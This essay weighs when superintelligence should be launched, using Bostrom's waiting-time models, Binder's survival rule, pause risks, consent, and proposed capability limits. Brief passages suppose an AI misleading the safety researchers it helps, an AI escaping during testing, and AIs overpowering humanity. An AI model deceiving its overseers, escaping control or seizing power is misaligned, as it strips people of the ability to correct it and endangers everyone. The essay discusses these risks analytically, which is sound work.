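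Suppose the death rate is 1% a year, which allows for some ageing among people now alive. If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, the risk at which they should launch falls from 18.6% to about 8%. The best wait then rises from 9.4 years to about 17 if the risk starts at 50%, and from 8 months to almost 9 years if it starts at 20%. Bostrom's conclusion that delays should usually be modest therefore depends heavily on a simplification that makes waiting look more deadly than it is.

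### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom goes on to add three refinements. These are the best waits when safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, with each row keeping the assumptions of the rows above it:

| Model | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
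| Life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years lengthens the wait before launch because most of the benefit lies far in the future. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. A life expectancy of 1,400 years shrinks to the equivalent of 33, while one of 40 years shrinks only to 18. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97.1% without discounting to 44%.

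If life would be better after the launch, people should wait less, but only up to a point. With 10% progress and a 3% discount rate, they should still wait if the risk is above about 34%, however good life would become. This is because a larger gain from a successful launch also makes it more valuable to improve safety first.

Better lives after the launch can reverse the effect of discounting. With a 50% starting risk, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after the launch is only longer. If life is also twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because people who discount the future more want the better life to begin sooner.

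Finally, an extra decade may be worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Bostrom allows for this with a gamma of 0.26, a typical value from health economics. This is much lower than the values Jones used, but it applies to total years of life instead of yearly consumption. Someone with this gamma would risk immediate death on a coin toss only if winning multiplied their remaining life by at least 2.6.

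That is still only mildly cautious. If future years aren't discounted and life doesn't get better, the same person would accept a 93% chance of death for a chance at 1,400 years. Evidence about how people value ordinary lifespans is a weak guide to whether they would want that gamble. Someone who thinks 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40 should accept a risk of at most 50%.

### Quickly to AGI, then a pause

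The models so far assume that a superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety research always advances at the same rate. Bostrom's more detailed model divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, developers are working towards AGI, and safety researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but developers delay using it widely.

He expects safety work to speed up at the start of the second phase, because researchers can examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them. In one version, they reduce the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. A risk of 50% would fall to about 35% in less than four months and to 26% after 1.3 years. Five more years would lower it only to 20%.

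The best pause therefore often ends when the rapid progress ends. If AGI already exists, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. These results account for discounting, better lives and risk aversion. In another version, the length of the pause also depends on the results of safety tests.

If people can speed up the first phase as well, doing so is often best in the model. Suppose the extinction risk is 50% today, AGI would normally take ten years, and safety research would remove 5% of the risk each year until then. With a pause of 1.3 years at the end, the risk at launch would be about 16%. But the best plan in the model is to reach AGI immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan adds ten percentage points of extinction risk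 but saves ten years.

This advice also depends on the death rate. In the model, about 22% of people would die during those ten years. Leaving aside deaths during the pause, which are the same in both plans, a person's chance of living to see a successful launch is 74% with the fast plan and 66% with the slow one. At today's death rate, only about 8% would die in ten years, and the slow plan would give the better chance, at 78%. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after the launch, the fast plan would still be slightly better, but its advantage would no longer come from saving lives.

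It also matters whether safety research speeds up once AGI exists. This is plausible, since faults are hard to find in a system that nobody has built. But an AI able to help with safety research might also be able to mislead the researchers. If researchers continued to remove only 5% of the risk a year, 1.3 years of work would lower it from 50% to about 47% instead of 26%. Developers who had hurried to AGI would then have a very dangerous system and no quick way to make it safer.

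The model also puts all the danger from AGI at the moment of launch. Bostrom acknowledges there may be no such moment, because companies may introduce AI gradually. An AI could also escape or fall into the wrong hands while its developers were still testing it, which would make a pause less safe than in the model. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, there may be little of the first phase left to shorten. Going slowly afterwards would then be the more important half of Bostrom's advice.

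The best length of the pause depends on what else happens during it. Near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people create biological weapons. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to less than seven months. If medicine lowered the death rate to 1 in 1,400 without AGI, the best pause for a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

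Waiting could make sense even before such treatments arrived, if people were confident they were coming. Bostrom suggests that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might be reasonable to wait 50 years to launch AGI, since most people now alive could expect to live that long. No other development he considers would do more to justify a long delay. He does not estimate how likely it is, saying only that large falls in mortality are unlikely to come quickly.

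### If death is not the worst outcome

All these models count death as the worst possible result. To see what this leaves out, suppose that a launch has a 1% chance of an outcome as bad as losing 14,000 years of life. That could mean 1,400 years of suffering, each ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good. With an extinction risk of p, launching now and never launching have equal value when

(0.99 − p) × 1,400 − 0.01 × 14,000 = 40

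The highest acceptable extinction risk is then about 86%, down from 97.1%. A 5% chance of the same outcome would lower it to 42%, and a chance of about 9% would make launching worse than never launching, even with no risk of extinction.

Even that would not necessarily mean waiting forever, because safety research might also lower the chance of such outcomes. But research that lowered only the risk of extinction would not reduce this danger, so the falling risk in Bostrom's tables is an incomplete guide to when a launch would be worthwhile.

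### What people want besides more years

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected to the paper on LessWrong, where Bostrom had posted it. Kulveit wrote that besides years of good life, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but thought that not all of these preferences would favour delay. Someone who cares about their grandchildren may want to wait, while someone with elderly parents may want to hurry. AI might also help people understand the world by explaining it better, and most people already use devices without understanding how they work. He said only that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis, which he had set aside for possible future work.

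That is the most important omission, because even a modest concern for humanity's survival can change the result. Another LessWrong user reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, launching after 8 months maximizes their life expectancy, at about 1,120 years. If they accepted about 1,000 years instead, they could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6%.

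Another objection in the discussion was that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. Suppose people in the Middle Ages had believed, correctly, that an experiment had a 5% chance of giving them 1,400 years each and a 95% chance of killing everyone. By the simplest formula, they should have gone ahead, since 5% of 1,400 is 70 years, more than they could otherwise expect. If they had, almost certainly nobody would be alive today. The example shows how little the formula protects later generations, though it doesn't show that people should never accept any risk to humanity.

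In the simplest model, as in Jones's models, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. One critic thought that almost everyone would find the certain deaths horrifying, and that the 97% chance of extinction is even worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to distinguish between a lottery that kills people and allowing technology to advance.

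Some readers defended Bostrom. One argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress, and that LessWrong users avoid taking this seriously even though their own parents are among those people. The reader rejected any moral view that treats everyone now alive as negligible beside the vast number of people who might live later, but admitted that the case for going faster depends largely on the risk being low. If the risk is under 5%, launching almost immediately is best in most of Bostrom's models. The defence is much weaker if the risk is 50%, because waiting nine years is then best in the basic model, even though that model counts only people now alive.

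Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper as support for going faster while ignoring its qualifications. Bostrom thought this was plausible. He said he was not good at keeping to a message and that trying much harder might remove whatever value his work had. The paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and Bostrom told Kulveit that, all things considered, he would not endorse a moral view that counts only existing people. He sees it as one part of a more complex moral view.

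Häggström, a prominent reader of the paper, describes it as arguing for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. That reading is incomplete, because the paper often recommends waiting, but Bostrom makes it an easy one to reach. The paper's first sentence rejects the comparison with Russian roulette without saying that the rejection holds only if future generations are ignored, and its slogan about harbours is easier to remember than its table of waiting times.

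### Is it now or never?

Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false choice. They think it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they want people to take the time to do it safely. They compare rushing ahead to jumping off a cliff because the altitude is uncomfortable, when there are other ways down the mountain.

This is a good objection to Bostrom's simplest model, but not to the later ones, in which people can wait as long as they like. The remaining disagreement is mainly about the size of the risk, which Yudkowsky and Soares put close to 100%. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 10% a year, waiting about 16 years is best even in Bostrom's basic model.

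In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in the brain preservation that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, would be a reason to launch later. He thought there was a decent chance that existing methods preserve brains well enough, and perhaps have for decades, but hardly anyone uses them. If people who died while waiting had a 30% chance of revival in a world with superintelligence, the expected loss from waiting would fall by almost a third. The calculation would then depend partly on whether people could be persuaded to sign up for preservation.

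Others think the choice may be close to now or never. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on steadily improving computer chips and a huge increase in investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", and restarting would be difficult. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

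A long winter could still be worth it. Suppose a pause delayed superintelligence by 20 years but lowered the risk from 50% to 5%. With the death rate in Bostrom's basic model, people would live about 820 more years on average, compared with 700 if superintelligence were launched now. If the present risk were only 20%, launching now would give them 1,120 years, and the pause would be a mistake. Even at a present risk of 50%, the pause would be a mistake if there were a 20% chance that development never resumed, because the average would fall to about 670 years, below the 700 from launching now. wolajacy's argument therefore holds only if the risk is fairly low or a pause has a substantial chance of becoming permanent. A fall in investment makes a delay likely, but it is weaker evidence that development would never resume, especially if chips kept improving.

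### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. Several concern pauses that fail to stop the dangerous work. Developers might move it underground or to less scrupulous countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, which would be less open and more interested in destructive uses. Parties to an international agreement might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict. Badly designed rules might slow useful products and create paperwork without making AI safer.

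A pause could cause other problems even if everyone obeyed it. If it came too early, it might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. It could cause a recession, and people might fight harder over resources in a poorer and more pessimistic world. A pause would also leave people exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that a more advanced AI might reduce. Enforcing it could require a powerful system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism.

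If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively afterward, and society would have had less practice living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, people might eventually be able to run a superintelligence on consumer hardware, which no government could control.

A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, decision-makers who had sincerely meant to go ahead might put it off again. They might also keep delaying if they were always healthy enough to wait a few more decades.

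The campaign could have side effects. If people ignored the warnings and no catastrophe followed, they might stop listening to anyone worried about AI. Calls for a pause could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race. Some campaigners might become violent, and AI companies might unite to play down the risks and push safety researchers aside. Bostrom accepts that a campaign could also do good without achieving a pause, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

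The list contains no probabilities, so its length is not evidence that a pause would do more harm than good. Many of the items are reasons to design a pause carefully, with good verification and no military exemption. The danger that a pause becomes permanent is harder to prevent by design, because any rule that ends the pause automatically could end it before AI is safe.

Bostrom prefers a voluntary pause, in which the leading developer uses its lead for safety work. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says any lead is now only a few months. That might be enough for the 3.6-month pause that his model recommends at a risk of 5%, but not for the 1.3 years it recommends at 20% or 50%. The longer pause would need competitors to stop too, through a voluntary agreement, a government moratorium or an international treaty. He considers these kinds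 of cooperation the most likely to go wrong. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period if neither were ahead, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

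## Whose interests count, and who may take the risk

In his timing models, Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and he often finds that the best time to launch superintelligence is within a few years. But more than twenty years earlier, he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that almost any delay was worth accepting if it made humanity safer.

### Counting people who may never exist

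In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) started from the unused energy of stars. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. A century lasts about 3 billion seconds, so if everyone lived for a century, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

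Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than developing advanced technology quickly, despite this apparent reason for haste. A delay loses only a little of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. If humanity could use those stars for a billion years, arriving ten million years late would lose 1% of the total, as would, on average, a one-point rise in the chance of extinction. He therefore reckoned that lowering the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a 30-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than three in 100 million.

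The argument hardly depends on the exact numbers, but it does require distant lives to count for almost as much as present ones. Bostrom thought it could still hold with some discounting of the future, but it fails at the 3% annual rate in his later models, which gives practically no weight to a life ten thousand years from now.

On the impersonal view, it is a loss if people who would have had good lives never exist. On the existing-people view it is not, because nobody suffers the loss. Bostrom explained in a footnote that this view tends to leave out future people altogether because almost any large policy changes when couples conceive, so different sperm fertilise different eggs and different children are born. If governments paused AI for 20 years, most people alive in 2100 would probably owe their existence to the pause, so it could not have made them worse off.

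Both views have implications that are hard to accept. If only existing people matter, they are allowed to leave behind a badly damaged world, as long as the damage starts after they die. If potential people count in full, people alive today might have to give up nearly everything for a tiny increase in the chance that trillions of others will exist.

The 2003 paper also anticipated Bostrom's later work. He wrote that if nobody now alive would live to see the stars settled, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster on the scale of poverty or disease but not one that outweighs everything else. If some people might live that long, the existing-people view should emphasize speed more, because a safe future would not help those who died before it came.

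### Eight months or 29 years

*Astronomical Waste* does not say how long to wait for superintelligence. Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder (2021) that gives an answer if all that matters is whether humanity survives. In the model, p is the risk of extinction at launch, k is the rate at which safety research lowers it, and b is the yearly risk of extinction from everything else, which a successful launch removes.

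Waiting another year makes the launch safer by kp. It also brings a chance b that something else destroys humanity first, which makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as kp is greater than b(1 − p), and the time to launch is when

p = b ÷ (b + k)

If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year and research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting improves humanity's chance of survival until the AI risk falls to about 0.94% (0.001 ÷ 0.106). Starting from a risk of 20%, that takes 29 years. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model for existing people was 8 months.

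| | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 29 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction at launch | 18.6% | 0.94% |
| Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | 81% | 96% |
| Average remaining life of people now alive, if 2.5% die each year | 1,120 years | 690 years |
| The same, if 1% die each year | 1,130 years | 1,060 years |

The two views conflict severely at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, but fairly mildly at a more realistic 1%. At 1%, existing people do best by waiting almost 9 years, which gives them an average of about 1,190 years of life. Waiting 29 years would reduce that average by about a tenth.

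Few people hold either view in its pure form, so it helps to know how much weight on the future would justify the longer wait. Even with the higher death rate, waiting 29 years is better than waiting 8 months if humanity's survival is worth more than about 2,900 years of life for each person now alive. That equals 240 billion lives of a century each. By one of Bostrom's cautious estimates, 10 million billion people could still live on Earth, so the longer wait would be better if each of them counted for more than about a forty-thousandth as much as a person alive today.

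Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls the appeal to future generations an impractical detour, because AI could kill everyone now alive within years. That is a good reason to leave future generations out when the benefits to existing people are modest. But when existing people might each gain 1,400 years of life, leaving future generations out can shorten the recommended wait for superintelligence from decades to months.

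Binder's rule has weaknesses of its own. Nobody knows b, and the length of the wait depends heavily on it. The wait falls from 29 years to 8 if b is 1% a year, and rises to 51 if b is 0.01%. If b never fell, humanity would eventually die out without superintelligence, so once safety research stopped making progress, following the rule would mean launching even a very dangerous one. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than extinction.

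Whoever makes the decision may use a different value of b. Suppose a government thinks it has a 2% chance each year of being overthrown or destroyed in a war, and that a superintelligence would protect it. If it cared only about its own survival, under the same rule it would launch at a risk of 16%, about 17 times the best level for humanity.

### Whether the welfare of AIs counts

If people who do not yet exist count, perhaps AIs that can feel should count too. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, thinks this idea is dangerous. He argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that some people at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happy AIs.

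He criticises total utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing across all beings that can feel. It gives no preference to humans. If AIs could get far more happiness out of each unit of energy than humans could, the theory would favour giving them the energy, even if humans ended up with none.

Hendrycks cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise that gives such AIs 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. He says this would leave humans in a terrarium, though 0.01% of the Sun's output is still about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The more serious problem is that humans would keep their share only as long as the AIs honoured the agreement.

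It is hard to tell how common such views are in the industry. Hendrycks cites estimates by one researcher, Andrew Critch at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and about 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. A few people have expressed such views openly. The computer scientist Rich Sutton said extinction would be acceptable if humans really were holding the universe back. But much of Hendrycks's evidence about Anthropic is a weak guide to what its leaders would do, because it consists of marriages and a shared house that link them to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

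He concedes that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse extinction. But he worries about a less extreme case, in which voters decide to keep AI under human control and some utilitarians release a powerful AI anyway because they think control would prevent a great deal of happiness.

*The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a utilitarian who gives no preference to any species can't simply apply the argument of *Astronomical Waste* to AI. A large asteroid would destroy civilisation and everything that might have come after it, whereas AIs that killed or overpowered humanity could still settle the galaxy and live good lives there. The post compares this change to one generation replacing another. It agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people who died, but adds that the same people would benefit most from faster medical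 progress. Its author thinks they should prefer speed if the risk is low, for example below 15%.

One reader called it a very strong claim that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. The author answered that it could be much better or much worse, and that nobody has a good reason to assume either. Delay could still be useful, because AIs that took over might feel nothing, or suffer, and people who waited could learn more about this before making a choice they couldn't reverse. If the future could last a billion years, even a very small improvement in the chance that its inhabitants were happy would justify waiting a few decades. So impartial utilitarians have a reason to delay even if they don't favour humans.

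We can use Binder's rule to see how much the value of an AI civilisation matters. Suppose the starting risk is 20% and a failed launch always leaves behind an AI civilisation worth half as much as a human one. The best wait would then fall from 29 years to 22. If the AI civilisation were worth 90% as much, the best wait would be 7 years, and launching immediately would be best only if it were worth almost as much as a human one. If it were full of suffering, the best wait would be longer than 29 years.

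Hendrycks would prefer Eigenism, in which people care about others according to how closely connected they are. That would protect humans from replacement while still allowing some concern for AIs. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion of his article, one commenter objects that people often feel closer to others of their own sex or race, so Eigenism might seem to justify sexism and racism. Another notes that impartiality would also have led to a conclusion that slave owners disliked, and their dislike did not make it wrong. Hendrycks shows that impartial concern for all minds could have alarming consequences, but not that the welfare of AIs counts for nothing.

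### Old and young, rich and poor

People now alive also have conflicting interests. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then under Bostrom's basic formula the average person should favor launching once it reaches 18.6%, while someone with a life expectancy of ten more years should accept 48%. If the risk started at 50%, the average person should want to wait 9.4 years. The person with the shorter life expectancy should want to wait only about four months, because they have just a 39% chance of living another 9.4 years.

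By contrast, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that rejuvenation is supposed to provide. They lose almost nothing by waiting while they are young, so they should want to wait for as long as the risk keeps falling substantially.

Poor people may also have more to gain from speed than rich people. Suppose that ageing remains unsolved and a successful launch raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60. The break-even risk is then 83% for a poor person whose life also becomes four times as good, and 44% for a rich person whose life becomes only 1.2 times as good.

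Bostrom argues that the case for launching superintelligence sooner is stronger if society gives extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. The interests of the old, the sick and the poor would then count for more, and most of them would gain from an earlier launch.

Giving extra weight to old people's interests can change whether it is better to launch superintelligence now or wait. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of failure, and that waiting 15 years would cut it to about 4%. In a group of five young people and one old person with ten years left, waiting raises each young person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to about 94%, but lowers the old person's from 80% to 21%. If all six count equally, waiting is slightly better, because an average of 4.9 of them would see a successful launch instead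 of 4.8. If the old person counts double, launching now is better.

However, it is debatable whether the old are worse off, since they have fewer years left but have already had more. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less, and thinks the total length of a life is a better measure of how fortunate someone is.

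Bostrom also considers the idea that people have had most of what life can offer by about 70. On this view, another few centuries would add little, while an early launch could keep young people from reaching 70, so the best launch date would be much later. He rejects the idea because people probably associate old age with the pain and loneliness that often come with it now, and a cure for ageing would remove much of both.

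In support, Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that old people value their lives, as he says, but it also weakens his claim that the sick have less to lose. Someone who would give up at most one month must value a year in poor health at least as much as eleven months in excellent health.

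The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the worse-off would share in the benefits. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would benefit, apart from the effects of timing. But extinction would kill everyone, while new treatments might go mainly to people who could pay for them. Suppose the benefits reached only one poor person in ten, and the lives of the other nine did not change. The break-even risk for a poor person who did not know which group they would be in would fall from 83% to 33%, below the rich person's 44%. Giving extra weight to the poor would then be a reason for more caution.

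### Does everyone have to agree?

These calculations treat the choice as if one person were making it on behalf of everyone. Häggström objects that nobody has given AI companies the right to make it. He imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should try to jump a drawbridge that has started to rise. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Even this reckless driver asks his passengers, but Häggström complains that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked almost none of the people whose lives his products might put at risk.

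Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. Häggström accepts that this rule doesn't carry over directly to superintelligence. If each of 8.2 billion people had a veto, somebody would certainly use it, and similar vetoes would have stopped most of the large projects that made the world richer. But without a veto, people who refuse consent still face the risk from superintelligence.

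He therefore asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent", given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom's timing paper, Häggström suggested a more definite minimum, the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and noted that Bostrom says nothing about consent. This omission matters because even if an action would raise everyone's life expectancy, that doesn't mean a company may take it without asking.

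A majority vote would be fairer than a decision by a few executives, but if 60% of people agreed, the other 3.3 billion would still face a risk they had rejected. Children, who would lose the most years in a catastrophe, usually can't vote, and future generations can't either. A vote in the United States could show only that Americans consented.

Societies already expose people to some risks without asking each of them. Pedestrians never agreed to share the streets with cars, and the average American has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying in a car accident over a decade. But most people benefit from roads, and a government that sees too many deaths can lower the speed limit. An extinction risk of 5% would be fifty times as large, and nobody would be left to change the rules afterward.

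The closest precedent may be the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question, and their report called ignition very unlikely but described further work as "highly desirable". The project went ahead without asking the public. The physicists were right, but that doesn't show they were entitled to take the risk.

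The benefits could outweigh a very small risk. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls an awful lot for a single product. But about as many people die from all causes in little more than an hour, so a product that brought forward a cure for ageing by even a day could save more than 8,000 lives.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström doesn't state his, but he thinks the present risk is far above it. He also warns against applying such a limit to one AI model at a time. If every new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

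People who die during a delay haven't consented to it either. About 0.76% of the population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths immediately, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points to save more lives than were lost by waiting. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, each additional year of delay would pass this test for about nine years. In reality, it would pass for longer, because treatments would take time to develop and reach patients.

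People who are dying have a strong claim to medical research, but a weaker claim to research that puts everyone's life at stake. Similarly, patients may accept a dangerous operation for themselves, but they can't demand one that might kill everyone else in the hospital. Consent therefore matters more for launching a superintelligence than for delaying it. The deaths during a delay still matter, and a government that imposed one would have good reason to spend far more on safer kinds of medical research.

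### What the public wants

Polls suggest that AI companies do not have the consent Häggström asks for. In the Future of Life Institute's polling, 64% of Americans wanted proof of safety first. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 63% of Americans in the nationally representative survey's 2023 round supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on AI that can feel. The ban on AI that can feel would avoid any conflict between human and AI welfare, because no AI would have welfare to protect. If such AIs existed anyway, 38% would give them legal rights.

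These answers show that people are worried, but not how they would weigh the danger against the benefits. Someone can want proof of safety and also want a cure for a parent's Alzheimer's disease, and a question that mentions only one of them does not show which matters more. Häggström guesses that most people would think it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. People could change their minds as they learned more about the benefits or the dangers.

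The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 would lift its proposed ban only with both public support and a scientific consensus on safety. Both conditions matter because voters might approve something dangerous, and scientists might agree on the safety of something most people don't want. But the statement does not explain how to measure public support or whether it must come from every country.

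### Limits that companies would agree on

AI companies have begun to propose limits of their own. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate on "pacing" the development of the most advanced AI, and to involve more outside observers. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November, proposing that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would need to have safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

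Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, much as in Conitzer's stories about ants. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

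If the promise is meant literally, no cure or amount of wealth could make up for a loss of control. That is a much stricter standard than a break-even risk, which always allows a large enough benefit to outweigh the danger. But every powerful AI carries some chance of a loss of control, and the passage does not specify how large a chance would be too large. The promise could be read as ruling out a risk of 0.1%, or only risks of 50% or more.

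Any limit also needs a measure of how capable an AI is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular tasks. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of text, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki says OpenAI published its own figures, although they help competitors, because shared safety measures are urgent (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

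Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the equivalent measure, called loss, and offered to work on shared measures, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay within such a limit and still make its models more capable.

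In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared downloadable models with the same perplexity and found that their abilities still grew 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35–75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, so advances that would otherwise take two years would take almost four. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over, especially if a cap made companies focus entirely on other ways of improving their models.

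A slowdown of that size could be useful if safety research continued at full speed, but it is far short of the 29-year wait that would be best if only humanity's survival mattered. It also would not provide the consent Häggström wants. Altman and Brockman call on other AI companies to accept the limits, but a company can agree to a limit, or later to a looser one, without asking the people whose lives are at stake. Governments could change this by writing the limits into law, which would give voters a way to tighten them or stop companies from going further.

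## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A limit on the risk from superintelligence is of little use if nobody can tell whether the risk exceeds it. Economists and statisticians have developed rules for making decisions without probabilities, but they often lead to different choices.

### Why expected value is hard to use

People face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Someone betting on a die faces only ordinary uncertainty, because they know that each number has a one-in-six chance. People can list some of the possible outcomes of superintelligence but have no reliable way to assign probabilities to them.

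*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) uses an election poll to show how much a precise figure can depend on an assumption. In May 2024, 54.4% of the poll's respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without any assumption about the rest, his support could have been anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't respond think like people who do. Contacting more people would not narrow that range if the response rate stayed the same. Similarly, surveying more AI researchers will not settle how dangerous superintelligence is, because none of them has seen one.

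Calculating expected value requires a probability for each outcome. Suppose the break-even risk is 50%, but the real risk is known only to lie between 5% and 95%. Building superintelligence then has a higher expected value than not building it at the low end of the range, but a lower one at the high end. Averaging expert estimates doesn't settle the choice, because the result depends on how much weight each expert gets. If Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's of more than 95% count equally, the average is about 48%, which favours building. If Yudkowsky's figure gets 60% of the weight, the average is about 57%, which favours not building.

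Estimates can vary widely without changing the decision if they all fall on the same side of the break-even risk. If they fall on both sides, people can either choose a probability anyway, knowing that it is partly a guess, or use a decision rule that doesn't need one.

### Launch now, wait or never launch

Dominitz and Manski describe two such rules. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. The statistician Leonard Savage criticised it in 1951 for considering only the worst case, and suggested looking at regret instead. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best choice for the case that turns out to be true. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

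The next table applies both rules to a simplified choice about superintelligence. The AI is either safe or deadly, and nobody knows which. People can launch it now, never launch it, or wait ten years to find out which it is and launch only if it is safe. The table shows the average remaining years of life for people now alive, based on Bostrom's figures of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it.

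| Option | AI is safe | AI is deadly | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |
| Wait ten years, then decide | 1,099 | 40 | 40 | 301 |

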